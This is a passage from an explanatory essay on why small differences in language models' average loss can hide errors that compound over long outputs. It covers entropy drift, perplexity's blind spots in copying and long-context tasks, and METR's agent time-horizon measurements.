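The first condition is the hardest to accept for language, because no model available to a developer matches the true distribution of everything people write. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that when this condition fails, errors can again grow with the length of the output, because the candidate model with the lowest loss may produce much worse text than the best candidate.

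In a hypothetical example, model A matches human writing on 99% of texts, but on the other 1% it gives every token a twentieth of the probability that token should have. That adds 3 nats per token to its loss on those texts, or 0.03 nats per token on average. Model B has an excess loss of 0.02 nats on every token of every text, so training selects B. At 1,000 tokens, B's total divergence is 20 nats on every text, and all of its output may be flawed. A would write like a human about 99% of the time at any length.

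Rohatgi and colleagues prove that this limit applies to any method that adds up a separate loss for each token. The error of such a method can exceed the best candidate's by a factor proportional to the length. They measure error with the squared Hellinger distance, which compares two distributions of whole texts and, unlike KL divergence, is always finite. Another method avoids the factor, but its comparisons of candidates on whole texts are impractical to compute. For one simple class of models, they show that no efficient method can do much better, under a standard assumption from cryptography.

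Their proof of the general limit uses an artificial case in which the model has separate parameters for each position and the best candidate is almost perfect. Real language models share parameters across positions, so they may not be affected this much, but the proof still means that Foster and colleagues' guarantee does not automatically apply to them.

### Measuring the drift

If errors accumulate as a model writes, it should become less certain about what comes next, and its entropy should rise. Braverman and colleagues found this rise in GPT-2, as described earlier, and in the other three models they tested, two of which used an older design. The smallest rise in perplexity was from 28.1 on real text to 34.7 on the model's own text. GPT-2 had the lowest perplexity on real text but the largest proportional rise, although the models were trained on different texts.

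Entropy drift is evidence of one particular fault, and a model with stable entropy can still write badly. Braverman and colleagues note that a model that picks each word independently, according to how common it is, has no drift, but its output is meaningless from the first sentence.

Cao and colleagues asked whether larger models would cure it. They suggest that a model goes wrong when it happens to write something it saw only once in training, and then has to continue from a situation it barely knows. More data makes each known item more familiar, but also introduces new rare ones. How fast the problem shrinks depends on how quickly the frequency of items falls from the most common to the least. If the item ranked r has a frequency proportional to 1/r^α, the chance of writing something seen only once changes with the amount of data m as

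m^(1/α − 1)

For code, α was about 1.5, so a thousand times more data should make such items ten times less likely. For stories, α was about 1.1, so the same increase should only halve their likelihood. For Wikipedia, α was about 0.9, so the same increase should bring no improvement.

The measurements roughly agreed. For prose, the gap between output entropy and loss hardly changed with model size in the older models, Llama 2 and Pythia. In the newer Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, it scaled as model size to the power of about −0.13, so reducing it tenfold would take a model about 50 million times larger. For code, the newer models had an exponent of about −0.35, so a tenfold reduction would take a model about 700 times larger. Cao and colleagues suspect that the newer models improved because developers finished their pretraining on better and less varied data, but most developers have not published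 enough detail to check this. The link between rare items and drift is plausible but not well established, because the evidence comes from only three datasets.

Developers can also reduce the drift by lowering the temperature, which makes likely tokens more likely and unlikely ones less so. Cao and colleagues found that models of different sizes needed about the same temperature to bring their entropy back down to the loss, which is further evidence that size alone was not solving the problem. In the largest models, instruction tuning lowered the entropy too far, to below the loss, and too little entropy tends to make text repetitive. Like instruction tuning, lowering the temperature raises the loss on human text.

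In theory, this trade-off between low loss and stable writing is avoidable. Braverman and colleagues showed that adjusting the probabilities of whole texts, instead of single tokens, removes the drift and cannot raise the loss, but this requires a sum over every possible text. Cao and colleagues approximated the adjustment one token at a time, by making a token less likely if the model would be very uncertain about the rest of the text after writing it. They proved that this works if someone can train accurate predictors of that future uncertainty. The method needs a separate predictor for each position and each token in the vocabulary, which means 50 million predictors for 1,000 positions and 50,000 tokens, so nobody is likely to build it.

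### Low perplexity and wrong answers

Pachocki proposed comparing models by perplexity. PYMNTS, a business news site, reported the proposal alongside an objection from Google DeepMind that a low score does not prove that a model is accurate. The objection comes from *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026), which appeared months before the proposal.

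Their theorem concerns a simple task in which the model receives a string of zeros and ones, followed by a stop symbol, and has to copy the string. Suppose that at every length there is some string, such as all zeros, that the model copies correctly, giving each correct bit a probability of at least 1 − γ. Then for every sufficiently long string of this kind, there is another string that the model copies wrongly with a log-perplexity barely above −ln(1 − γ). If the model is completely certain about the first string, γ is zero and its log-perplexity on the second approaches zero as the strings get longer.

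The proof relies on an earlier theorem by Pasten and colleagues that changing one bit in a long enough input hardly affects the model's predictions. So if we change a single zero to a one in a long string of zeros, the model still copies it as all zeros and gets that bit wrong. This error barely raises the log-perplexity, which averages the loss over every bit in the string. Suppose the string has 10,000 bits, and the model gives the correct value a probability of 0.0001 for the changed bit and 0.9999 for every other bit. Its log-perplexity is about 0.001, close to perfect, but its copy is always wrong.

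The theorem applies to transformers that predict from left to right and encode token positions in one of the usual ways. It also assumes that the model always chooses the more likely bit. A model that samples at random instead will probably still fail on the second string if the string is long enough and the model is confident enough to copy the first one reliably. Veličković and colleagues compute the log-perplexity with the model's own copy as the preceding text, whereas the usual loss uses the correct string. This should make little difference here, because the copy and the correct string differ by only one bit.

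Veličković and colleagues tested the prediction on a small transformer and on Gemma 3 4B, one of Google's open models. They compared a string of 0s with the same string ending in a 1. As the strings got longer, the two log-perplexities moved closer together, while the probability of copying the final 1 fell sharply. The results for Gemma were noisy, partly because it sometimes predicted an early end to its answer.

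More training on the same task may not correct the error, because the wrong bit's contribution to the training signal is also divided by the string's length and approaches zero as the strings grow.

The theorem proves that each such model fails on some string, but it doesn't show that failures are common or give a practical estimate of how long the string has to be. A developer who needs exact copying can test for it directly. The theorem matters because it proves, for one task, that the average loss can be low even when a single wrong token makes the whole output wrong.

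Averaging is not the only problem that Veličković and colleagues identify. Even for a single yes-or-no answer, the loss depends on the model's confidence as well as its accuracy. If a model is right with probability a and always gives its chosen answer a probability of c, then

loss = −a ln c − (1 − a) ln(1 − c)

| Accuracy | Confidence | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 0.551 |
| 80% | 80% | 0.500 |
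| 90% | 99.9% | 0.692 |

The model with 80% accuracy has the lowest loss of the three. Of the two more accurate models, one is underconfident, and the other is so confident that each mistake incurs a loss of nearly 7 nats. At 99.9% confidence, a model would need about 93% accuracy to match the loss of the model in the middle row.

To see how often this happens, they trained a small transformer to classify strings by whether they contain an odd or even number of ones, and saved a copy every 100 training steps. On new strings of up to 16 bits, like those in training, copies with lower loss tended to be more accurate (a correlation of −0.94). On 128-bit strings, copies with higher loss tended to be more accurate, and the most accurate copy had one of the worst losses. This is one small model on a task where transformers are known to perform poorly at unfamiliar lengths. Still, the result suggests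 that loss is a better guide to accuracy on text like the training data than on longer or less familiar problems, where people often most want to know how a model will perform.

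## How distant context enters the average loss

In the copying task that Veličković and colleagues studied, one wrong bit has almost no effect on the average loss over a long string. Likewise, when a word in ordinary text depends on something thousands of tokens earlier, predicting that word badly barely changes the average.

Suppose one token in 1,000 depends on a fact stated far back, such as the name of a character's sister. A model that uses this fact gives the right name a probability close to 1, while a model that misses it gives the name a probability of 0.7%, which adds 5 nats to the loss on that token. Averaged over 1,000 tokens, the difference is only 0.005 nats per token, enough to raise the loss from 1.900 to 1.905. But a 10,000-token story contains about ten such names, and the second model will probably get all ten wrong when it writes a story of that length.

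A difference of 0.005 nats is easy to overlook. Doubling the sample length, as described earlier, changed Llama-3.1-8B's loss by about ten times as much. If the inconsistent model predicted common words slightly better, and this lowered its loss by 0.006 nats per token, it would have the lower loss of the two.

### The loss at each position

An evaluator can average the loss separately at each token position across many documents. The resulting curve usually falls steeply at first, as the subject and style become clear, and then flattens. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) condenses the curve into one score, the average loss on the 500th token minus the average loss on the 50th.

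*Forgetting Transformer* (2025) explains how to read the slope. If the documents start at random points, the 100th token is no harder to predict than the 90th, given the same amount of preceding text. A lower loss on the 100th therefore shows that the model benefits from the ten extra tokens of context, which are the most distant ones. A flat curve can mean either that the distant text is useless for prediction or that the model cannot use it.

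The curve also averages over different kinds of words. For GPT-J, an early open model, *Black-box language model explanation by context length probing* (2022) found that the overall loss seemed to level off at 16 to 64 tokens of context. Proper nouns were the hardest words to predict from short contexts, but their loss kept falling as the context grew, and beyond 162 tokens they were easier to predict than common nouns. Readers are also likely to notice inconsistencies in names.

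More recently, Scheibner (2025) found in *Large language models and the entropy of English* that the overall loss on many English texts keeps falling over much longer contexts, up to at least 10,000 characters, or roughly 2,500 tokens. As the context grew, the models became almost certain about an increasing share of the characters.

Models with similar average losses can have quite different curves of loss by position. In *L²M*, Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues (2025) trained several models on 4,096-token passages from old books. A 355-million-parameter GPT-2 had a higher loss than a 790-million-parameter Mamba at early positions, but had caught up by the later ones. GPT-2 is a transformer, which stores information about every earlier token, so its memory grows with the text. Mamba compresses the earlier text into a memory of fixed size. Chen and colleagues prove that the size of a model's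 memory limits how much it can carry over from one part of a text to the next, though a large memory does not guarantee that the model uses it well.

The loss on real text can hide a growing excess loss. Chen and colleagues avoided this by repeating the comparison on artificial data with a known distribution. GPT-2's excess loss was about the same at every position, while that of the smaller Mamba models grew as the sequence went on.

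### How much distant text could help

Mutual information sets the limit on what a model can gain from earlier text. If X is the first half of a document and Y is the second, then

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

The mutual information between the two halves of a text is how much an ideal predictor's total loss on the second half would fall, on average, if it read the first half. It is zero if the halves are independent.

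Chen and colleagues used Llama 3.1 405B to estimate the mutual information between the earlier and later parts of a text, by comparing the model's loss on the later part with and without the earlier part. On books and Wikipedia articles, the mutual information grew as a power of the text's length, L^β, over thousands of tokens. The fitted β depended on the text, where they split it and the estimation method, and for uneven splits it ranged from about 0.6 to 0.83.

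If β is 0.8, the halves of a text ten times longer share 6.3 times as much information. But the second half also has ten times as many tokens, so the saving per token falls to 63% of what it was. A longer text therefore has more connections for a model to get right, but each one affects the average loss less.

The same law implies a shape for the loss curve. If the entropy of a text of n tokens is a constant rate times n plus a term that grows as n^β, the lowest possible loss at position n is approximately

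entropy rate + c × n^(β − 1)

The table uses a β of 0.8 and an invented c of 1.

| Position in the text | Lowest possible loss above the entropy rate (nats) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.40 |
| 1,000 | 0.25 |
| 10,000 | 0.16 |
| 100,000 | 0.10 |

In this example, increasing the context from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens lowers the loss by 0.09 nats per token, and increasing it to 100,000 lowers the loss by another 0.06. Averaging over a fixed window shrinks these reductions further, because a gain that requires 3,000 tokens of context can only appear after the 3,000th position, in roughly the last quarter of a 4,096-token window. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) makes the same power-law assumption and writes the average loss as a sum of the gains from each additional token of context.

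These estimates probably understate the information in distant text. A model that uses the earlier part badly reduces its loss by less than an ideal predictor would, and models are more likely to use it badly in long texts. Llama 3.1 70B and DeepSeek V3 gave lower estimates than the 405B model at long lengths. Chen and colleagues therefore expect the true β to be higher than their fits.

Researchers used to study long-range structure through the mutual information between two single tokens a given distance apart, which is easier to measure but can be misleading. In a text that picks one token at random and repeats it forever, any two tokens share as much information as possible, however far apart they are, yet a reader who knows only the last token can predict the rest perfectly. Chen and colleagues also construct two artificial distributions in which the information between distant tokens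 declines in the same way, but the information between halves grows as a power of the length in one and only logarithmically in the other. The information between halves is the better measure because a story's consistency depends on combinations of many earlier words.

### Scoring only the tokens that need distant context

*Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* argues that low perplexity on long inputs may reflect only how well a model handles nearby text, although developers have often cited it as evidence that the model can use such inputs. In *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (2026), for example, a method for extending Llama-2-7B's context reduced the model's perplexity on long arithmetic inputs, of up to 16,384 tokens, from over 100 to about 15. But its perplexity on the answer digits was about 16, worse than the 10 that comes from guessing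 among ten digits.

*What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) traces the problem to averaging over tokens. The researchers first used LongEval, where a model has to find a number in a long prompt. Most of the answer repeats the wording of the question, so a model can predict that part without finding the number. Perplexity on the number was closely related to accuracy, while perplexity on the other tokens was almost unrelated to it.

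Ordinary documents have no marked answers, so Fang and colleagues needed a way to find the tokens that depend on distant text. They have a strong evaluator model predict each token twice, once from everything before it and once from only the preceding 4,096 tokens. A token counts as a key token if it meets both of these conditions:

ln P(token | full context) − ln P(token | short context) > 2

ln P(token | full context) > −2

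The full context therefore has to make the token at least 7.4 times more likely and give it a probability of at least 13.5%. A character's name qualifies if it has a probability of 5% given the last 4,096 tokens and 50% given the whole book. The second condition excludes tokens that are hard to predict even with the full context. On LongEval, where the right answers are known, the two measures together separated answer tokens from the rest with 98.2% accuracy, compared with 85.6% for the first alone.

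LongPPL is the tested model's perplexity on the key tokens only. Fang and colleagues computed it for various models on 50 government reports of up to 32,000 tokens and compared the results with the models' scores on LongEval and two broader sets of long-document tasks, LongBench and RULER. Lower perplexity should go with higher scores, so a good measure has a correlation close to −1.

| Measure | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
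|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | −0.11 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Perplexity weighted towards key tokens | −0.43 | −0.21 | −0.17 |
| LongPPL | −0.96 | −0.86 | −0.84 |

The weighted version keeps every token but multiplies its loss by the ratio of its two probabilities, up to a maximum of 5. It was a weaker measure than LongPPL, but it works as a training loss, which Fang and colleagues call LongCE. After 200 steps of training on long passages from books, Llama-2-7B scored 24% on LongEval with the ordinary loss and 46% with LongCE. In a run on scientific papers, LongCE raised the LongEval score only from 14% to 16%, though it raised the RULER score by almost 7 points. The extra predictions add about 80% to the computation needed for training. Helm, Daheim and Gurevych (2025), in *Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling*, tested several other weighting schemes and also found that unequal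 weights help. The model that scores the tokens can be much smaller than the one being trained.

*Cracks in the Foundation* (Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues, 2026) provides an independent test using 26 models of about 7 billion parameters, trained on the same data and differing only in design details such as how they attend to earlier tokens. After each model's context was extended in the same way, scores on HELMET, a set of long-document tasks, ranged from 29.9 to 56.4. Training loss before the extension explained 29% of the variation in these scores, and training loss during the extension explained only 6%. The paper's per-model results imply that LongPPL explains about 65%.

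These results also suggest roughly how much the key tokens can change the average loss. LongPPL ranged from 3.41 to 5.21 across the 26 models, a difference of 0.42 nats per key token. If key tokens made up 1% of the text, that difference would change the average loss by only 0.004 nats. The share could be higher, but Fang and colleagues found that distant text strongly affected fewer than 10% of the tokens in government reports. Even at 10%, the average loss would change by only 0.04 nats.

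LongPPL counts a token only if the distant text made it more likely, so it leaves out the cases where the distant text was misleading. A model that gives every character a high probability of reappearing would do well on the names that do reappear, and LongPPL would leave out most of its errors elsewhere. Because LongPPL counts only some tokens, we also can't convert it into the probability of a whole text or into a value of k. It can also rank individual models wrongly. One of the 26 models had a LongPPL of 3.47 and scored 46.9 on HELMET, while another had a worse LongPPL of 4.28 but scored 53.7.

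LongPPL also does not replace ordinary perplexity on short texts. When *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) compared ways of writing out step-by-step reasoning, two versions of LongPPL had correlations of 0.60 and 0.62, against 0.82 for ordinary perplexity. Even on long texts, the evidence against ordinary perplexity is mixed. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) lists three studies that found no correlation between perplexity and long-document ability, but also cites experiments by Lu and colleagues that support perplexity as an indicator.

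### Whether late improvements come from distant context

Dilution might matter less as models approach the entropy floor. Missed distant facts contribute 0.005 nats, only 2% of Chinchilla's excess loss of 0.25 nats. If a better model had removed nearly all the other errors and had an excess of 0.01 nats, those facts would account for half of it. Removing those 0.005 nats would barely show on a chart, but it could make long stories consistent. This would also be one reason for Pachocki's expectation that small improvements near the floor bring large gains in ability.

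The argument assumes that models learn local patterns first, and some evidence supports this. Scheibner found that loss at long context lengths develops differently from loss at short ones during training, which suggests that models learn long-range structure only gradually. *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs* (2025) trained small versions of GPT-2 on 200 million to 750 million tokens. Each amount of data had a best context length, beyond which more context made the predictions worse. This length increased with the amount of data, so a model apparently needs a lot of text to learn to use distant context.

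Models also seem to have plenty left to learn from distant text. *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (2026) reports that long documents have a similar statistical structure at scales that differ by many orders of magnitude, so more distant text keeps providing new patterns. In *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early*, Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.22 billion parameters on about 100 billion tokens of long text, after ordinary training on shorter text. Its loss on key tokens kept falling along a predictable curve, and its RULER score kept rising with no clear sign of levelling off. The loss cannot follow that curve forever, because the fitted formula eventually gives a negative loss, which is impossible.

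But none of this shows that most of the remaining loss is on rare tokens that depend on distant text. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) found that doubling the context improved the predictions of more than 40% of tokens in almost all its tests. Most of these improvements could be tiny, so a small share of tokens could still matter most, but the gain from distant text isn't confined to the tokens LongPPL counts. Some of the remaining loss may also have nothing to do with context. A model that hasn't learned where Elvis was born will miss "Tupelo" however well it uses the preceding pages, and late improvements might come mostly from learning facts like this.

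In the 26 models of Bertsch and colleagues, loss during context extension barely predicted which models would handle long documents well, which is a reason not to read much into small differences in loss. But this doesn't refute the argument, because models trained on only about 150 billion tokens are probably still far from the lowest achievable loss.

A more direct test would measure how much of each late improvement in a frontier model's loss comes from key tokens. Qiao and colleagues already compute both LongPPL and the perplexity on tokens that distant text does not help to predict. If a developer published both figures for successive base models, along with the share of tokens in each group, we could see whether key tokens account for more of the improvement as the loss falls. Nobody appears to have done this for a frontier model.

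## From accuracy per step to the length of task completed

Even a drop in loss too small to see on a chart could greatly lengthen the tasks a model can finish, if the drop comes from the tokens that decide whether a task succeeds. The simplest model of this effect treats a task as a series of steps that must all succeed. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, a task of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. The length at which the success rate falls to s is therefore

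length = ln s ÷ ln p

At 99% accuracy per step, half of all 69-step tasks succeed, because ln 0.5 ÷ ln 0.99 is 69. Raising accuracy to 99.9% increases the length at which half of tasks succeed to 693 steps.

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 80% of the time | Steps completed 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 | less than 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
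| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

When errors are rare, the length of task a model can complete is inversely proportional to its error rate per step, just as k is inversely proportional to the excess loss. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds only 0.9 percentage points to a test score, but it removes nine errors in ten. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) argues that short tests can therefore make progress look slower than it is. If a model improves from 99% to 99.5% and then to 99.75%, the second gain in accuracy is half the first, but the length doubles both times.

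### LeCun's argument

In March 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, used the same formula in a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed", which he showed at a debate at New York University. He argued that every token has some probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which falls exponentially towards zero as n grows. If e is 1%, only about one in 23,000 answers of 1,000 tokens is correct.

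The arithmetic is right, but the length at which errors become a problem depends on e. If e is one in a million, about half of all answers 693,000 tokens long are correct. A person with a small, constant chance of making an unnoticed mistake would also be almost certain to fail at a long enough task. The formula also assumes that errors are equally likely at every token, independent of one another and never corrected, and each of these assumptions is doubtful.

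An error is more likely to ruin an answer at some tokens than at others. Many tokens in a proof follow almost automatically from the ones before, and many others have harmless alternatives. If a 1,000-token answer has 20 tokens where a wrong choice would ruin the answer, and the model gets each of them wrong 1% of the time, the answer is correct 82% of the time.

Errors also cluster, because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose the error rate per step is 0.1% on half of all tasks and 1.9% on the other half, averaging 1%. If errors were independent and the rate were 1% on every task, 0.7% of 500-step tasks would succeed. With this split, 30% would succeed, nearly all from the easier half.

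Repairing errors makes the largest difference. A model that notices and fixes 90% of its errors has an effective error rate a tenth as high, so it can complete tasks about ten times as long. Its success rate still falls exponentially with length, but more slowly. Checking the work in stages can avoid this exponential decline. At 99% accuracy per step, a 690-step task succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts. If the model instead splits the task into ten parts of 69 steps and redoes each part until it passes a check, each part takes two attempts on average, so the whole task takes about 1,380 steps and always succeeds eventually. This requires a check that never misses an error. A good set of software tests can come close to that, but no comparable check exists for an essay or a research plan.

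*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reports some evidence that AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks, can repair their mistakes. In transcripts of failed attempts, newer models were much better than an early GPT-4 at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating actions that had already failed.

### Adding numbers for a hundred turns

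Sinha and colleagues tested whether accuracy per step stays constant, using a task that needs neither planning nor outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up that word's number and add it to a running total.

The models first answered directly, without reasoning. All except the two smallest, which have 4 billion parameters each, were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. If accuracy were constant, it would have to be about 95.5% per turn or less to produce this result. But accuracy began near 100% and fell as the task went on. Larger models lasted for many more turns than smaller ones, even where both were nearly perfect on the first.

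Accuracy might fall because the transcript gets longer, or because it contains more of the model's own mistakes. To separate these causes, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones and varied the share that were wrong. When all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy on turn 100 was still lower than at the start, but the drop was smaller in larger models and almost vanished in those with more than 200 billion parameters. When more of the earlier answers were wrong, accuracy on turn 100 fell further, and larger models were no less affected.

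Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They argue that pretraining teaches a model to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and the most likely continuation of a transcript full of mistakes contains more mistakes. If so, LeCun's formula overestimates how often models that answer directly will succeed, because it assumes a constant error rate.

Reasoning before each answer removed the effect. Qwen3 models trained to reason were as accurate on turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning trained them toward the right answer instead of the most likely continuation. Another is that they work out each turn afresh, as their reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. For models that did not reason, deleting the earlier turns helped, but asking them to check their own answers did not fully solve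 the problem.

Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. Each model received many words at once and had to add up their values. Its score was the largest number of words it could handle with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, could not handle even four words. Its reasoning version, DeepSeek-R1, handled over 100, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. Under the constant-error model, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 9,750 steps.

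These were leading models in 2025. The task is artificial, and a model that could use a calculator or run a short program would not need to do the addition itself. The researchers also found self-conditioning in more realistic tests of agents, but the steps of a real task vary in difficulty and there is often more than one correct route, so nobody can simply count them.

### A half-life for AI agents

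METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by the time a human expert needs to complete it, rather than by the number of steps. As *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, agents attempt a large set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR fits a curve to their success rate against human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the fitted success rate is 50%. This horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent works, since agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

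Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant rate of failure per minute of human time fitted METR's early data about as well as METR's own curve, which has an extra parameter. An agent would then have a half-life, like a radioactive atom:

success rate = 0.5^(task length ÷ 50% time horizon)

Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent that completes half of one-day tasks would complete a quarter of two-day tasks. Compared with the horizon for 50% success, the horizon for 80% would be 0.32 times as long, the horizon for 99% about 1/70 as long, and the horizon for 99.9% about 1/700 as long. Ord thought this pattern suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks, all of which must succeed, and that agents were not good at recovering from mistakes.

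A constant failure rate did not fit the human results. People completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, so a constant failure rate predicts that they would complete 0.4% of 12-hour tasks. (Ord's text gives 6.25%, which is the rate after four half-lives, but 12 hours is eight.) They actually completed more than 20%. This may be because people are better than models at correcting mistakes, or only because the figures combine people of different abilities.

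A constant failure rate looked like a worse fit for agents as more results came in. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons 4 to 6 times shorter than the 50% horizons, while a constant rate predicts a factor of about 3. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, compared with the 93 minutes a constant rate predicts. In February 2026 Ord concluded that agents' failure rates probably decline as a task goes on.

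Part of this discrepancy could come from the curve METR fits. METR (2026) warns that a few failures on very easy tasks can flatten the curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. For recent models, other reasonable curves reduce the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%. If both maximum corrections applied to Opus 4.5, its 80% horizon would be 0.29 times its 50% horizon, close to the ratio of 0.32 expected from a constant failure rate.

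Zhao (2026) raises a more basic problem in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. Even if METR had measured the curve perfectly, it could not establish that failure rates decline within a task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve. In the earlier example, every task had a constant error rate of either 0.1% or 1.9% per step. After 100 steps, 86% of the tasks still free of errors are easy ones, so the average error rate among the remaining tasks has fallen from 1% to 0.35%, even though no task's own rate has changed. Real tasks of similar length do differ this much. METR reports that, among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

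Zhao used repeated attempts at the same task to separate the two explanations. If the failure rate within a task is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a similar two-hour task. The two one-hour successes are less likely if the rate falls during the task, and more likely if it rises. In METR's published data, Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling rate for any model. For the five leading models in the older release, the results suggested a rising rate. Nine of ten leading models in the newer release showed the same pattern, but none did when Zhao used only the tasks for which METR had timed people.

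A rising rate in this analysis could mean that agents get worse as they work, or that difficulty for a model grows faster than the time a person needs. To tell which, researchers would have to run the same task at several lengths, as Sinha and colleagues did with their sums.

### How long the horizons are now

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's estimates as about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set and METR had too few harder ones to find its limit. Only 31 of the 228 tasks METR was using by then took people eight hours or more (METR, 2026). In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

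METR has since added much longer tasks and published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026). According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, the latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and this horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. In early 2025, Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of about 7 months.

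The trend is more certain than the individual time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyses the data to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 40-hour horizon would become 17 or 92 hours.

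The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder than 2-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The failure rate per minute of human time cannot be constant across this range.

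The kind of task matters at least as much as its length. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports that in October 2026 OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks and 35% of its four-to-eight-hour ones without human help. Both figures are far below what a horizon of a working week would suggest. They also fall more slowly with length than a constant failure rate predicts, since doubling the length would then reduce 46% to 21%, its square. In METR's update, models did worse on work that calls for judgment. When asked to design new tests of AI systems, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

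### From error rates to loss

Under narrow conditions, the link between loss and success on a task is exact. Suppose a task depends on certain decisive tokens, each with only one correct value, and the other tokens don't matter. If the model samples from its own probabilities, the chain rule gives

success rate = e^(−total loss on the decisive tokens)

Even if the error rate changes from step to step, the model succeeds half the time when its total loss on the decisive tokens is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

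However, the decisive tokens, like tokens that depend on distant text, may barely affect the average loss. Suppose one token in 200 is decisive, and at each of these the model gives the wrong values a combined probability of 2%. It will complete tasks of about 6,900 tokens half the time, and the decisive tokens will add 0.0001 nats per token to its average loss. Reducing the 2% to 0.2% would extend the length to 69,000 tokens but lower the average loss by only 0.00009 nats. Because the limits on whole-text divergence cover every kind of error, they guarantee very little about long tasks.

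The loss also doesn't measure self-conditioning, because evaluators compute it on human text. A model that gets better at continuing any text it receives may even become more likely to follow its own mistakes with more mistakes.

Finally, developers can change the success rate without changing the base model. If the model always chooses its most likely token, it never outputs a wrong value that has a probability of 2%. Checking each part of the 690-step task raised its success rate from about 0.1% to 100% at the same accuracy per step. DeepSeek built V3 and R1 on the same base model, so they share the same pretraining loss, yet R1 could add up more than 25 times as many numbers in one turn as V3.

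## Why predicting generic text could produce skill at particular tasks

Pretraining lowers the average loss over all kinds of text, but success at a task depends on a few decisive tokens. There are four arguments for why lowering the average loss could improve performance at particular tasks. Each combines some mathematics with an assumption about what people write.

### Tasks inside ordinary text

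A model usually needs to know the answer to predict what follows "the answer is". *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), the paper that introduced GPT-2, applies this idea to translation, using examples found in ordinary web pages. On one page, a man who hates the word "perfume" says that it is somewhat better in French, and the next word is "parfum", which a model that knows no French has little chance of predicting.

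A translation system learns by lowering its loss on the translated words, given the original. Training on web pages that contain translations lowers the loss on the same kind of words, along with all the other words on the page. So a model that predicts all text as well as possible must also predict translations as well as possible. The open question for Radford and colleagues was whether training could produce such a model in practice. In their preliminary experiments, models learned tasks much more slowly by predicting general text than by training on the tasks directly.

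We can calculate how close to the ideal a model has to be. Sort the tokens of generic text by task, and let w be each task's share of the tokens. The total excess loss ε is then a weighted sum:

ε = w₁ε₁ + w₂ε₂ + w₃ε₃ + …

Each task's excess loss is an average KL divergence, so it can't be negative, and a good result on one task can't cancel a bad result on another. The excess loss on a task is therefore at most the total divided by the task's share:

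εᵢ ≤ ε ÷ wᵢ

| Task's share of the text | Limit if the total excess is 0.25 nats | Limit if the total excess is 0.001 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token in 10 | 2.5 | 0.01 |
| 1 token in 1,000 | 250 | 1 |
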